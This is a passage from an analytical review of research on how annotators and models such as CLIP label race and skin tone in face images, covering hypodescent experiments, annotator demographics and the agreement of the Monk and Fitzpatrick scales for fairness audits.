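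Feliciano had expected gender to affect only how often annotators saw someone as multiracial. She suggests that women may be more racially inclusive and therefore more willing to call someone White, but the data can't rule out that the result reflects the habits of five individuals.

### What changed with the annotators' race

Psychologists have proposed that people might either exclude doubtful cases from their own group or include more varied faces because they know the group's variety better. Feliciano expected White and Latino students to be more inclusive, but she found no sign of either pattern. Having a larger share of White annotators did not lead to more "White" labels, and the chance of a "Black" label did not vary with the annotators' race.

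However, majority labels can hide a small in-group effect. A White student who labels an ambiguous face White changes the majority label only if the other students are nearly evenly split. Feliciano's null result therefore doesn't rule out a modest effect that a comparison of individual answers might have detected.

Panels with more Black annotators gave fewer "White" labels and more mixed results. The predicted chance of a mixed result rose from 0.08 with no Black annotators to 0.19 when they made up 60% of the panel. But only two of the 29 students were Black, so their share of a panel could not exceed two in seven, or 29%. Linear interpolation between the two predictions gives a chance of about 0.13 at that share.

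Feliciano takes this as a sign that Black people see race in more complex ways than other groups do, but two students are too few to support that conclusion. A mixed result also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone saw the person as mixed. Under the 60% rule, three dissenters out of seven are enough to prevent a majority label, so if two students had a narrower idea of "White", one more dissenter would be enough to produce a mixed result.

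The predicted chance of a "Latino" label was 0.21 when none of the annotators were Asian and 0.25 when 60% were. Eleven students were Asian, so this estimate rests on more people, but the difference is small. Feliciano speculates that the children of recent immigrants may classify others as non-White to raise their own status. She did not measure anything that could test this, and she urges caution about all the observer effects because the group of students was small and specific.

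### Why earlier studies reached different answers

For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Harris (2002) showed photographs to 1,672 first-year college students in a web survey and asked them to identify each person's race. The students' race, sex and familiarity with racial groups all affected their answers. According to Feliciano's summary, White, Asian and multiracial students were more likely than others to place a photograph in their own group, but Black students were no more likely than others to choose "Black". Women chose multiracial labels more often than men did.

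The photographs probably account for part of the difference. Harris chose photographs of people who looked racially ambiguous. In Feliciano's sample, 85% of the daters had ticked only one category, and the students agreed about most of them. An annotator's own tendencies have little influence on the label when nearly everyone sees a face the same way, and more when the face could belong to two groups. Psychologists studying mixed-race faces have also found that the observer matters, according to Duke Today's *How People Perceive Multiracial Faces Isn’t Always So Black and White* (2023). The effects in an audit of ordinary photographs should therefore be smaller than those Harris found, and concentrated on the ambiguous faces.

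Feliciano's study used thousands of photographs, so it is a good source on the kinds of people annotators disagree about. Harris's is far better for comparing groups of annotators, because 1,672 students labelled its photographs, compared with 29 annotators in Feliciano's. Feliciano found no in-group effect, but this does little to undermine Harris's finding of one, especially since she looked for it in majority labels. Both studies found that annotators' race had little effect on who was labelled Black, and this result is more convincing because it appeared with both kinds of photographs.

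Herman (2010), in *Do You See What I Am?*, seems to contradict Harris. Observers in her study saw close to half of the multiracial adolescents as belonging to a single race. Neither the observers' own demographics nor their exposure to people of other races affected how well their perceptions matched the adolescents' self-identification.

But Herman's result concerns matches with self-identification, while Harris examined which labels people chose. Suppose two groups of annotators label the same 100 people, 50 who identify as White and 50 who identify as Latino. The first group's only errors are labeling ten of the Latino people White, and the second group's only errors are labeling ten of the White people Latino. Both groups match self-identification for 90 people, so Herman's measure would show no difference, even though the first group counts 60 White people and the second counts 40.

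An audit that reports the share of each race depends on those counts. Herman's finding suggests that different groups of annotators are similarly accurate, but it does not show that they would produce the same totals.

### Classifiers trained by different groups of annotators

A classifier trained on people's labels could also learn the labelers' habits. This matters for FairFace, whose labels came from Mechanical Turk workers. *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks* (Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that more than two-thirds of Mechanical Turk workers identify as White.

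Kafkalias, Herodotou and colleagues (2022), in *Bias in Face Image Classification Machine Learning Models*, trained separate classifiers on labels from men, women and members of four racial groups. They hired 388 annotators through the online platform Clickworker to label 597 faces from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection with one picture of each person. They trained each classifier on its group's majority answer for every picture the group had labelled. They did the same for ratings of attractiveness and trustworthiness.

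Because 69% of the annotators were White, the other groups had labelled far fewer pictures. Kafkalias and colleagues therefore trained an extra classifier on a random subset of the White annotators' labels. The accuracy figures below are percentages on test pictures:

| Source of the labels | Pictures | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotators | 597 | 98 | 80 |
| Men | 596 | 94 | 32 |
| Women | 592 | 95 | 76 |
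| White annotators | 597 | 93 | 69 |
| White annotators, reduced set | 128 | 88 | 65 |
| Asian annotators | 106 | 88 | 65 |
| Black annotators | 165 | 81 | 56 |
| Latino annotators | 114 | 86 | 76 |

The three smaller groups should be compared with the reduced White set, and that comparison removes much of the apparent effect. The classifier trained on Asian annotators' labels has the same two scores as the one trained on the reduced White set. The Black annotators' classifier scored nine points lower on race and the Latino annotators' eleven points higher, but the test sets must have been very small. If a fifth of the pictures were kept for testing, the Black annotators' classifier was tested on 33 pictures, and nine points is about three of them.

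Kafkalias and colleagues also do not specify whether they scored each classifier against its own group's labels or against the database's labels, which average the answers of about 47 annotators per picture. If they used the group's own labels, low accuracy would mean that those labels were hard to learn, perhaps because the group's members disagreed. If they used the database's, it would mean that the group saw the faces differently from most people.

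The most striking number in the table is the 32% for race with labels from men, which Kafkalias and colleagues do not explain. They report that most of the race classifiers gave similar answers, naming only the Black annotators' classifier and one trained on random labels as exceptions. A classifier that had learned from men's labels to classify race very differently should also have been an exception, so the 32% may reflect a failed training run or a misprint. The figure only weakly supports the gender differences in Feliciano's study.

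The classifiers' agreement with one another is better evidence. Most pairs gave the same gender label to about 90% of the faces and the same race label to about 75%. The Black annotators' classifier agreed with the others less often, averaging only about 80% on gender and 50% on race. The White annotators' reduced and full sets produced classifiers that agreed closely on both tasks, so a small number of training pictures does not seem to fully explain this lower agreement.

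Noisy labels could be another cause. The annotators supplied 2,370 sets of answers for 597 pictures, or about four per picture, so the "majority" answer in a smaller group must often have come from one or two people. But this was also true of the Asian and Latino groups, whose classifiers did not diverge in the same way. The Black annotators may have applied different boundaries, as the two Black students in Feliciano's study may have done. Kafkalias and colleagues could have tested this by training classifiers on several random groups of annotators of the same size as the Black group. If those classifiers had agreed with the others on race much more than 50% of the time, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

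In a second experiment, Kafkalias and colleagues used a small neural network to predict an annotator's race or gender from that person's four answers about a face and the database's own values. The network was right 70% of the time for race and 66% for gender. The researchers found both results significantly better than random guessing, but that is a weak baseline for race. If the test data had the same racial mix as the annotators, a program that always answered "White" would have been right about 69% of the time.

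The gender result is more informative, since only 52% of the annotators were men. But the network could use the attractiveness and trustworthiness ratings as well as the race and gender labels. Even if men and women labeled race identically, it might predict an annotator's gender from how attractive they found the faces.

### Annotators' backgrounds and other judgements

The effect of annotators' backgrounds is easier to isolate when a study recruits equal numbers from each group. Haliburton and colleagues did this in a study of how people judge income, which a photograph cannot establish. They recruited 98 annotators, 14 from each of the seven FairFace categories, with equal numbers of men and women. The portraits showed 56 people who had reported their own ethnicity and sex. Each annotator saw 14 of them, one for every combination of ethnicity and sex, and rated each person's income on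 a scale from "low" to "high". An earlier study by members of the same team used FairFace's crowd-labelled faces and found mostly similar results.

The annotators' ethnicity affected their income estimates and accounted for about 14% of the variation between annotators that their sex did not explain. This result is fairly weak on its own because the paper reports 40 such tests, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about one in 25 tests if ethnicity had no effect (p = 0.04). Annotators' ethnicity had a clearer effect on how competent they thought the people in the photographs were (p < 0.001).

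Haliburton and colleagues also tested whether the effect of the annotator's ethnicity depended on the ethnicity of the person in the portrait. For income estimates, they found no significant evidence that it did (p = 0.21). Some annotator groups gave higher estimates overall, but the study did not show them favouring their own group. The pictured person's ethnicity had a much clearer effect (p < 0.001), whoever was judging. A more diverse set of annotators could balance out differences in how people use the scale, but would not remove a stereotype that all the groups share.

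In a second study, Haliburton and colleagues asked 210 people to draw boxes around objects in ten street images from Waymo, a self-driving car company. The accuracy of the boxes also varied with the annotators' ethnicity, even though stereotypes about people could hardly affect the task. Differences in experience, equipment or time spent on the task might explain the result. The same differences could affect race labels, so a gap between two groups' labels is not enough to show that the groups see race differently.

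## Mixed-race faces sorted by people and by CLIP

Two annotators who disagree about the boundary of "White" can still give almost every face the same label, because most faces in an ordinary dataset are far from that boundary. Suppose they sort 100 faces into two categories and agree on all 90 that look typical, but on only five of the ten in between. Their raw agreement is 95%, even though they agreed on the ambiguous faces no more often than they would have by flipping coins. Faces near a boundary are therefore the hardest test of agreement and the best evidence of where an annotator or classifier draws the line.

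Psychologists have used photographs, computer blends of two faces and family trees to study how observers sort mixed-race faces by race.

### The multiracial Chicago faces

The Chicago Face Database, which Kafkalias and colleagues used, originally contained only people who identified with a single race. Ma, Kantner and Wittenbrink (2020), in *Chicago Face Database*, added 88 multiracial people (62 women and 26 men) recruited around Los Angeles. Volunteers reported their parents' racial backgrounds, and the researchers accepted only those with mixed heritage. Most reported both Asian and European ancestry. Everyone wore the same grey T-shirt in front of a white background, so clothing and setting gave no clues.

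The raters were 499 Mechanical Turk workers, 72% of them White. Each labelled ten faces, giving about 57 labels per face. On average, only 10% of a face's labels were "Biracial or Multiracial", although all 88 people pictured had reported mixed ancestry. Another 26% were "Hispanic/Latino", 21% "Black", 21% "Asian", 19% "White" and 3% "Other".

Ma and colleagues do not report a kappa for race, but their averages and standard deviations allow an estimate like the one for the dating profiles. By this estimate, about 45% of pairs of raters gave a face the same race label, and Fleiss's kappa was about 0.31. The kappa paradox cannot explain this low score, because the raters spread their answers widely and would have matched by chance only 20% of the time. Carelessness is also an unlikely cause, because by the same method about 98% of pairs agreed on the gender of these faces, for a kappa of roughly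 0.95.

Part of the disagreement comes from overlapping labels on the list. For someone with a Chinese mother and a White father, "Asian", "White" and "Biracial or Multiracial" are all defensible, so two raters who see the face in the same way may still choose different labels. Ma and colleagues remark that 60% agreement on a race label, the minimum for Feliciano's majority labels, would be fairly high for multiracial faces.

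### Hypodescent in a face-morphing experiment

Hypodescent is the tendency to assign a person of mixed race to the parent group with the lower social status. American law once required it. *Evidence for Hypodescent and Racial Hierarchy* (Ho, Sidanius and colleagues, 2011) notes that in some states, such as Missouri, a fraction like one-eighth Black ancestry made a person legally Black, while in Alabama "one drop" was enough. As late as 1985, a Louisiana appeals court refused to let a woman with a distant Black ancestor change her official race from "colored" to White.

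To find out whether people still see faces this way, Ho and colleagues made one Black, one Asian and one White face, each averaged from photographs of four men. They then used software to blend the White face with each of the other two in small steps. In some trials, participants started with the Black or Asian face and pressed a key to make it gradually Whiter, stopping when they considered the person White. In other trials, they started with the White face and stopped when they considered the person Black or Asian. Fifty people did this in steps of 5%, and another 86 in steps of 1%.

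The table converts all results to the percentage of the blend that came from the White face when participants changed the label. The last column averages the two directions.

| Blend | Steps | Turning White | Turning Black or Asian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black–White | 5% | 67.8 | 52.9 | 60.4 |
| Asian–White | 5% | 62.6 | 53.7 | 58.1 |
| Black–White | 1% | 62.1 | 55.1 | 58.6 |
| Asian–White | 1% | 56.5 | 53.2 | 54.9 |

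Ho and colleagues emphasise that a face had to be more White to be seen as White than it had to be Black or Asian to be seen as Black or Asian. People who are slow to change their minds would overshoot in both directions, so the gap between the two directions alone is not evidence of hypodescent. The averages are more convincing because, if the delay is the same in both directions, it cancels out and the boundary still lies at 55% to 60% White instead of 50%.

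However, every result in the table depends on the same three composite faces. A 50% blend is halfway between two faces in the software, but it may not look halfway. If the Black composite was more typical of its group than the White one was, the blends would look more Black than White even to an unbiased observer. The researchers matched the Black and Asian composites for distinctiveness and darkness, but they do not describe matching either to the White one.

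The 86 people also sorted blends one at a time, with two seconds to press "W" for White or "M" for minority. They chose "minority" much more often than "White" for the 50% blends. White participants called the half-Black blend White more often than others did, so the annotators' own race had some effect, as in Harris's study of ambiguous faces.

### Why other experiments found something different

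Neither task had a "Multiracial" key. Chen and Hamilton (2012), in *Natural Ambiguities*, studied how readily people use that category. Across six experiments, perceivers labelled multiracial people "Multiracial" less often than the researchers would expect if the category were as natural as the single-race ones, and they were slower to use it than single-race labels. Some perceivers did recognise mixed faces as mixed, so hypodescent is not the only way people sort them. But the results suggest that single-race labels come to mind first, which would make hypodescent more likely when people are in a hurry.

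Ho and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Peery and Bodenhausen in which participants mostly called Black–White faces Black when they had to choose quickly between "Black" and "White", but not when they had unlimited time and could answer "multiracial". Because the time limit and the options changed together, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

In another experiment, Ho and colleagues used no faces and set no time limit. They asked 217 people to imagine a child with two White grandparents and two Black or two Asian ones, and to rate the child on a seven-point scale where 4 meant equally White and minority. The average rating was 3.82. This lean towards the minority group was statistically significant but small, as one would expect when the scale includes the correct answer.

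A missing category can also create apparent hypodescent. Ma and colleagues cite research in which people who saw Black–White blends from the middle of the range called them Hispanic more often than Black or White. The instructions for the two-key task defined "minority" as Asian or Black, but someone who thought a blend looked Latino would probably have pressed "M" anyway. The researchers would then have counted that response as evidence that the face looked Black. This problem affects the morphing task less, because a Latino-looking stretch in the middle would delay the change of label in both directions, and the delays would largely cancel out in the average.

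Answers vary in a similar way when people describe faces in their own words. In *How Do Multiracial and Monoracial People Categorize Multiracial Faces?*, Asian, White and multiracial participants all tended to describe Asian–White faces as Asian, White or Hispanic.

Studies that use blended faces could also exaggerate or understate what happens with photographs. According to Ma and colleagues, blending smooths out irregularities, which makes faces more attractive and less realistic, and some studies, including Chen and Hamilton's, compared blended multiracial faces with real photographs of single-race people. Participants may have hesitated over a blend partly because it looked odd. However, other research that Ma and colleagues review found more hypodescent with real biracial faces than with computer-generated ones.

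Researchers often choose "ambiguous" faces that a group labels Black half the time and White half the time. Ma and colleagues warn that half the group may always say "Black" and the other half always "White". Each observer would then be consistent, but observers would differ in where they draw the boundary. The same average could also arise if every observer wavers, in which case one person's labels would change on a second viewing. An auditor could tell these cases apart by showing the same faces to the same people twice.

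Political views may be one reason the boundaries between racial categories differ. *On the ideology of Hypodescent* found that political conservatism predicts labelling racially ambiguous faces as Black.

### Skin tone against facial structure

Observers could also place the boundary differently because they rely on different features. If one annotator judges mainly by skin color and another by the shape of the nose and mouth, they will agree about a dark-skinned person with typically African facial features but may disagree about a light-skinned person with the same facial features.

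Strom, Zebrowitz and colleagues (2012), in *Skin and Bones*, measured this weighting in 39 White and 26 Black American students and 48 Korean students in Seoul. The students rated how Caucasian, African and Asian each of 60 White, 60 Black and 60 Korean faces looked, on scales from 1 to 7. They also rated skin tone. The researchers measured facial structure, including nose width, jaw width and lip thickness. They calculated how much of the variation in the race ratings each kind of cue explained after accounting for the other.

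Each group of students rated three sets of faces in three ways, giving nine tests per group. The table shows how many of these tests were significant, and how much variation was explained in the test of how African the Black faces looked.

| Perceivers | Significant tests: skin tone | Significant tests: structure | Black faces, African rating: skin tone | Black faces, African rating: structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
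| White | 2 | 6 | 0% | 32% |
| Black | 7 | 6 | 40% | 19% |
| Korean | 8 | 4 | 19% | 17% |

The paper's discussion gives the structure counts as four for Black perceivers and six for Koreans, but its results show the reverse. With the corrected counts, Black perceivers used the two cues about equally often, although skin tone was clearly the stronger cue when they rated Black faces. The correction does not affect the finding that White perceivers relied more on structure.

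Strom and colleagues suggest that White Americans may ignore skin tone because they feel pressure to be "colour-blind". The study did not measure such pressure, so this explanation remains a guess. The comparison also somewhat favours facial structure, because the researchers used eleven measurements of structure but only one skin rating, and eleven measurements will explain some of the variation among 60 faces by chance.

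These results seem to conflict with Feliciano's, in which skin colour was the strongest cue and the annotators all seemed to use the same cues. They also seem to conflict with earlier experiments that *The Development of White-Asian Categorization* (Dunham, Dotsch and colleagues, 2016) summarises. Those experiments varied skin colour and facial features independently along the whole range from White to Black, and skin colour influenced adults about four times as much as facial features did. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. Strom and colleagues asked how typical a face was among faces of the same race, which vary less in skin colour than a mix of Black and White faces. Their study therefore shows that groups of people can weight the cues differently, but not that they would give different race labels.

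### Where CLIP changes its label

CLIP's developers had reported that it gave the label "White" to only 58.3% of the faces labelled White in FairFace, while it matched the labels of 91.3% of the other faces. In *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) adapted Ho and colleagues' experiment to test whether CLIP had learned hypodescent.

The researchers started with photographs from the original Chicago database, whose subjects had reported their own race. An image generator turned a Black, Asian or Latino face into a White face of the same gender in 20 equal steps. They made 1,000 such series for each of six pairings, or 126,000 images. For each image, they checked whether CLIP placed it closer to "a photo of a White person" or to the same phrase with the other group's name. The table shows the percentage of images closer to the minority label as that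 group's share of the blend falls.

| Series | 75% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian–White women | 98.6 | 92.9 | 89.1 | 84.6 | 52.7 |
| Latina–White women | 92.2 | 81.5 | 75.8 | 71.4 | 50.3 |
| Black–White women | 97.6 | 79.7 | 69.7 | 58.2 | 18.6 |
| Black–White men | 96.5 | 67.5 | 53.8 | 42.5 | 10.8 |
| Asian–White men | 84.4 | 55.3 | 47.2 | 40.1 | 11.1 |
| Latino–White men | 77.4 | 52.7 | 45.2 | 39.2 | 19.9 |

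At the midpoint, CLIP preferred the minority label in four of the six series. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that CLIP, like people, shows hypodescent.

CLIP's results only loosely resemble people's. Ho and colleagues morphed only men's faces, so their results should be compared with CLIP's for men. Interpolating between the columns puts the change in CLIP's majority label at about 52% White for Black–White men, compared with 59% to 60% for people, and at about 48% White for Asian–White men, compared with 55% to 58% for people. CLIP was therefore nearly neutral on men's faces, changing labels close to 50% White, while people changed labels at a higher percentage.

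CLIP's strong effects were all for women, whereas Ho and colleagues' family-tree experiments found stronger hypodescent for men. People also applied hypodescent more strongly to Black–White faces than to Asian–White ones, but among women, CLIP's effect was stronger for Asian–White faces. This fits poorly with the claim that CLIP learned the American racial hierarchy, which, according to Ho and colleagues, places Asians above Black people.

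Unfamiliarity is another possible explanation. Wolfe and colleagues mention research in which people with more experience of Black faces were more likely to call mixed faces White, and suggest women from minority groups may be rare in CLIP's training data. They also suggest that captions describe women's looks more often than men's, which could make CLIP more sensitive to features it associates with race in women.

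A simpler explanation is the wording of the phrases. In the Black–White male series, an image's similarity to the White phrase barely changed, while its similarity to the Black phrase fell as the face became Whiter. The label changed where the two similarities crossed, so anything that lowered similarity to the White phrase would make CLIP choose "White" later in the series. Wolfe and colleagues interpret the nearly constant similarity to the White phrase as a sign that CLIP treats White as the default race, but they acknowledge that other phrases might give different results.

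If the White phrase simply scores too low, CLIP should also fail to label many unmixed White faces White, which is what its developers found on FairFace. This could also explain why CLIP still gave about half of the Asian–White and Latina–White women the minority label when their faces were 75% White. An auditor would still undercount White people, but not because CLIP applies a special rule to mixed ancestry. Blends of two White faces would be a useful control, because if CLIP gave many of those a minority label too, the wording would be the better explanation.

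CLIP also behaved differently when it had more options. In the same male series, intermediate faces were on average closest to "mixed race", a label that people seldom choose for real multiracial faces. But similarity to this label was higher near the Black end and fell towards the White end, whereas it should have peaked in the middle if CLIP were detecting a mixture. "Multiracial" scored lower than "White", although it means much the same as "mixed race", so the wording mattered a great deal.

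The findings date from 2022 and apply to one version of CLIP, which then accounted for over 98% of CLIP downloads from a popular model library. They may not hold for the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) links the biases of such models to their training data, which suggests that models trained on different data would place the boundary elsewhere.

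### How a shared bias raises agreement

Wolfe and colleagues did not report human labels for their blends, so nobody can calculate how often CLIP agrees with people on them. The human results show how classifiers would score if such labels were the standard. If people call a Black–White blend White only when it is at least 60% White, and 100 test faces are spread evenly over the whole range, a classifier with its boundary at 50% would differ from people on about ten faces and score 90%. A classifier that had learned the human boundary would score 100%. If all the test faces were between 50% and 60% White, the first classifier would score 0% and the second would still score 100%.

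The second classifier scores higher because it has the same bias as the people who supplied the labels. The higher score is valid in an audit of perceived race but misleading in an audit of self-identification. Both classifiers would be wrong about someone who identifies as Black and White, and the second would more often label that person Black, as Feliciano's students did with multiracial daters.

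## Skin tone ratings in place of race labels

Much of the appeal of rating skin tone instead of race is that an annotator can match skin to a colour swatch even when no race label fits. For example, a face that is half Black and half White has no correct label on a list that offers only those two races. Instruments can also measure skin colour, because it comes from compounds that absorb light, mainly melanin and haemoglobin (*Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, 2026).

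*Skin Deep* also argues that an auditor who suspects that a face recognition system fails more often on dark skin should sort the test pictures by skin tone. The system receives only pixels, whereas race depends partly on social history, and every society draws racial boundaries differently. Appearance varies widely within a race and overlaps between races.

The argument for using skin tone ratings is weaker for audits that count people. Skin colour did not help separate East Asian from White faces in FairFace, so a count by skin tone could not reveal that a dataset contains few East Asians.

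### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale to predict how skin would react to ultraviolet treatment. Type I always burns and never tans, while Type VI never burns and tans deeply. According to *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* (2024), the original scale covered only non-Hispanic white people, and Types V and VI were added later. The survey calls it a mistake to use the scale as a proxy for skin colour, because it correlates poorly with instrument readings. *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations by Experts* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2022) cites research that found a high correlation between Fitzpatrick type and one instrument reading, the melanin index. But it points out that dermatologists consider a patient's hair, eyes and history of sunburn, so a type estimated from one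 photograph may differ from the type a doctor would assign in person.

The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a ten-tone scale that describes only colour, and Google released it in 2022. It has more dark tones than the Fitzpatrick scale but fewer tones overall than the 36-tone von Luschan chart, where annotators may struggle to tell neighbouring shades apart.

Researchers often adopt a scale without checking how consistently people use it. Of the 50 computer vision papers that *Skin Deep* reviewed, only nine described their procedure in detail, analysed the uncertainty of the ratings and reported how many people had each skin tone.

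### How closely annotators agree on the Monk scale

Two of the researchers who relabelled Open Images in 2021 later worked with Monk to test his scale on photographs. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, assembled 1,515 images and 31 videos of 19 models who together covered all ten tones. A photographer finished shooting each model within four hours, so that tanning could not affect the results, but varied the lighting, pose and expression. Monk chose the picture that best represented each model's skin and approved its label, which served as the reference. The researchers paired this picture with one of the same model in more difficult lighting.

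Five professional photographers in India and five in the United States rated the first set of pictures, then the more difficult set about a week later. The researchers chose photographers over dermatologists because dermatologists in a pilot study had tried to judge the skin under people's clothes. The median rating was within one tone of Monk's label for 88.9% of the pictures among photographers in India and 83.4% among those in the United States. A programming error had left only 18 models in this test, so the gap between the two groups is one or two pictures.

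The larger crowd consisted of trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana, with five people from each country rating every picture. Their combined median was within one tone of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 models. On average, it was 0.78 tones away, in good lighting and in bad, so the crowd did about as well as the photographers.

However, "within one tone" is a lenient standard. If both the labels and the guesses were spread evenly over ten tones, random guessing would meet it 28% of the time. Agreement with Monk also shows only that annotators use the scale as its designer intended, and an instrument that measures skin color might give a different result.

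Within each country, annotators' ratings of the 19 models pictured had an intraclass correlation of 0.86 to 0.94. This is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people pictured rather than from differences between annotators or other errors. It tends to be high when skin tones range from very light to very dark, as they did here.

*Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a statistic can make agreement look stronger than it is. One expert assigned Monk tones to all 3,564 people in the dataset, and two other annotators labelled 1,000 of them, 100 from each tone. On average, annotators chose the same tone for only 38.8% of people, but they were within one tone for 88%. The intraclass correlation was 0.939 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.935. Alpha would fall to about 0.57 if the disagreements were equally large but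 the people were spread evenly over just four neighbouring tones.

The most relevant of these figures depends on the audit. Confusing neighbouring tones has little effect on a comparison of very light and very dark skin, but it can seriously distort a count of people by skin tone.

### Regional differences and the number of annotators

The photographers' ratings gave the first hint that a rater's location matters. In one case, photographers in India mostly chose tones 3 to 5 for a model whom photographers in the United States placed at 5 to 7. But the two groups differed significantly on only three pictures, and one or two such differences could easily arise by chance in about 36 comparisons.

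The crowd's ratings provide better evidence. Schumann and colleagues found that they differed significantly by region, both for the 19 models and for 86,809 faces in Open Images rated by annotators from the same five countries. The significance tests don't measure how many tones apart the regions were. But each region's median was less than one tone from Monk's label on average, so the medians of any two regions must have been less than two tones apart on average.

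The researchers recommend at least ten annotators per image, two from each of at least five regions, instead of the usual three. For well-lit pictures, one from each region is probably enough. They based these numbers on the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliable the average of several ratings will be:

reliability of k ratings = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rating. Its lowest value for any country was 0.82, for the pictures in difficult lighting. At that value, three ratings have a reliability of 0.93 and ten have 0.98, a small gain for more than three times the work. The regional differences are a better reason to follow the advice, because the random errors of ten annotators from one country would cancel out but any tendency they share would remain.

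Schumann and colleagues also suggest hiring annotators from the region where the pictures come from or where people will use the system. That may be sensible, but it makes the correct tone depend partly on whose perception the auditor wants to record.

### Dermatologists, crowds and an algorithm

Studies of race labels usually compare a classifier with people, or people with one another. Groh and colleagues made both comparisons for skin type, using 320 textbook images of skin conditions. Three dermatologists estimated the Fitzpatrick type in each image, two companies, Scale AI and Centaur Labs, had crowds rate the images, and an algorithm calculated a type from the pixels.

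The algorithm discards pixels whose colour is outside a preset range for skin. From the rest, it calculates the individual typology angle (ITA), using lightness (L*) and the position between blue and yellow (b*):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π

If b* is 20, a lightness of 70 gives an angle of 45 degrees and a lightness of 30 gives −45 degrees, so lighter skin has a larger angle. The researchers converted angles to Fitzpatrick types using the cut-offs that best matched the dermatologists' labels for the pictures in the study, which gave the algorithm an advantage.

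The table shows how closely each source matched the individual dermatologists.

| Source of the labels | Same type | Within one type | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another dermatologist | 50–55% | 92–94% | 0.84–0.86 |
| Scale AI crowd | 48–58% | 91–94% | 0.86–0.88 |
| Centaur Labs crowd | 38–43% | 79–88% | 0.83–0.88 |
| ITA algorithm | 27–40% | 69–76% | 0.52–0.57 |

Both crowds came closer to the dermatologists than the algorithm did, and Scale AI's crowd matched the dermatologists about as well as the dermatologists matched one another. The algorithm was within one type 69% to 76% of the time, but chance would account for much of that. The dermatologists put about 60% of the images in Types II and III, so an algorithm that assigned types at random in the same proportions would be within one type about 58% of the time. The algorithm also made some errors that a person would hardly make,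 such as sometimes counting a dark-skinned patient's white underwear as skin.

The crowds' results depended on far more ratings per picture than most image audits can collect. Scale AI supplied an average of almost 500. When Groh and colleagues averaged only three of them, the correlation with the first dermatologist was 0.74. It rose to 0.84 with 12 ratings and levelled off near 0.88. Centaur Labs counted a worker's ratings only if at least 40% of that worker's recent answers matched the reference labels, which built in some agreement with the experts. This filter cannot explain the main result, because Scale AI did not use it and its workers matched the dermatologists more often.

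The researchers call the crowds comparable to experts because of the correlations. A correlation does not fall if one group rates everybody one type lighter, and the two crowds differed in this way. On 16,577 pictures from a larger dataset, their labels were within one type of each other 85% of the time, but Centaur Labs' crowd put 5,561 pictures in Type I and Scale AI's put 2,947 there. An auditor would report that 34% of the pictures show the lightest skin type using Centaur Labs' labels and 18% using Scale AI's.

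The dermatologists also rated 70 pictures on which the two crowds differed by more than one type. Correlations between dermatologists fell to between 0.59 and 0.66, those between crowds and dermatologists ranged from 0.32 to 0.63, and the algorithm's were close to zero. Some of the crowds' decline was inevitable, because two crowds that far apart cannot both match a dermatologist. But the pictures were also hard, since the dermatologists agreed less with one another too. Groh and colleagues recommend sending such cases to experts.

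Their negative result applies to a simple formula, not to every classifier. Matias and colleagues trained a neural network on their Monk labels and report that about 90% of its predictions were within one tone of the expert's label, after giving rare tones extra weight. That is close to the 88% for their human annotators, but the network's training and test labels came from the same expert. The FairFace tests also used training and test labels from a single source.

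### How faces and names affect the rating

*Skin Deep* also reports an experiment on how the design of a rating task affects the ratings. Each of 165 annotators in the United States, 78% of them White, rated six pictures on a continuous line above the Fitzpatrick or Monk swatches. They marked a lower and an upper limit for each person's skin tone. The swatches ran from light to dark for some annotators and from dark to light for others. Some saw portraits, while others saw medical pictures of skin conditions, which showed only part of a face or none.

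Annotators agreed more closely on the portraits (p = 0.0015 for one limit and 0.0029 for the other). The order of the scale affected how certain each annotator was (p = 0.029) but did not significantly affect agreement between annotators. The gap between a person's two limits tended to be narrower when the scale started with dark skin, except when annotators used the Fitzpatrick scale on medical pictures. *Skin Deep* gives p-values for these effects but not their size in tones.

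A face may help people judge the lighting, or it may suggest a race and lead them to choose a tone they associate with that race. In the second case, a shared assumption about race would raise agreement. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it used only 12 portraits and 11 medical pictures. Disease can also change skin colour, which might have lowered agreement on the medical pictures whether or not they showed a face.

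Other experiments show that apparent race can change perceived skin colour. *Hearing in color*, by Lyngs, Cohen and colleagues, describes a 2006 study by Levin and Banaji in which Americans saw faces of identical brightness as lighter when the features were typical of White Americans than when they were typical of Black Americans.

A name can have a similar effect without changing the picture. In *Colored Perceptions*, Garcia and Abascal (2016) showed ten faces to each of 560 adults in the United States. They chose faces that people were about equally likely to call White or Hispanic, and randomly gave each a Hispanic or non-Hispanic name, such as Margarita or Margaret. Participants matched the skin in each picture to one of 11 tones shown directly below it.

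The average rating was 3.45 with a non-Hispanic name and 3.71 with a Hispanic name, about 0.26 tones darker. The difference was 0.37 tones for men's faces and 0.16 for women's. Garcia and Abascal take the overall difference to mean that about a quarter of participants rated the same face one tone darker. But nobody rated the same face under both names, and larger shifts by fewer people would produce the same average.

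The effect is small compared with the ordinary spread of ratings for one face, a standard deviation of about 1.4 tones. It might also be smaller for faces whose race seems obvious. Because pretest participants associated the Hispanic names with a lower social class, the experiment cannot show whether race, class or a suspicion that the person was an immigrant caused the shift. Any of these causes would be a problem for an audit, and adding annotators would not remove the problem.

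Skin colour was also the strongest cue when Feliciano's students labelled race. Judgements of race and skin tone therefore seem to influence each other, so an auditor cannot assume that skin tone ratings are free of racial judgements just because annotators were not asked to label race.

### Whether skin tone avoids the problems of race labels

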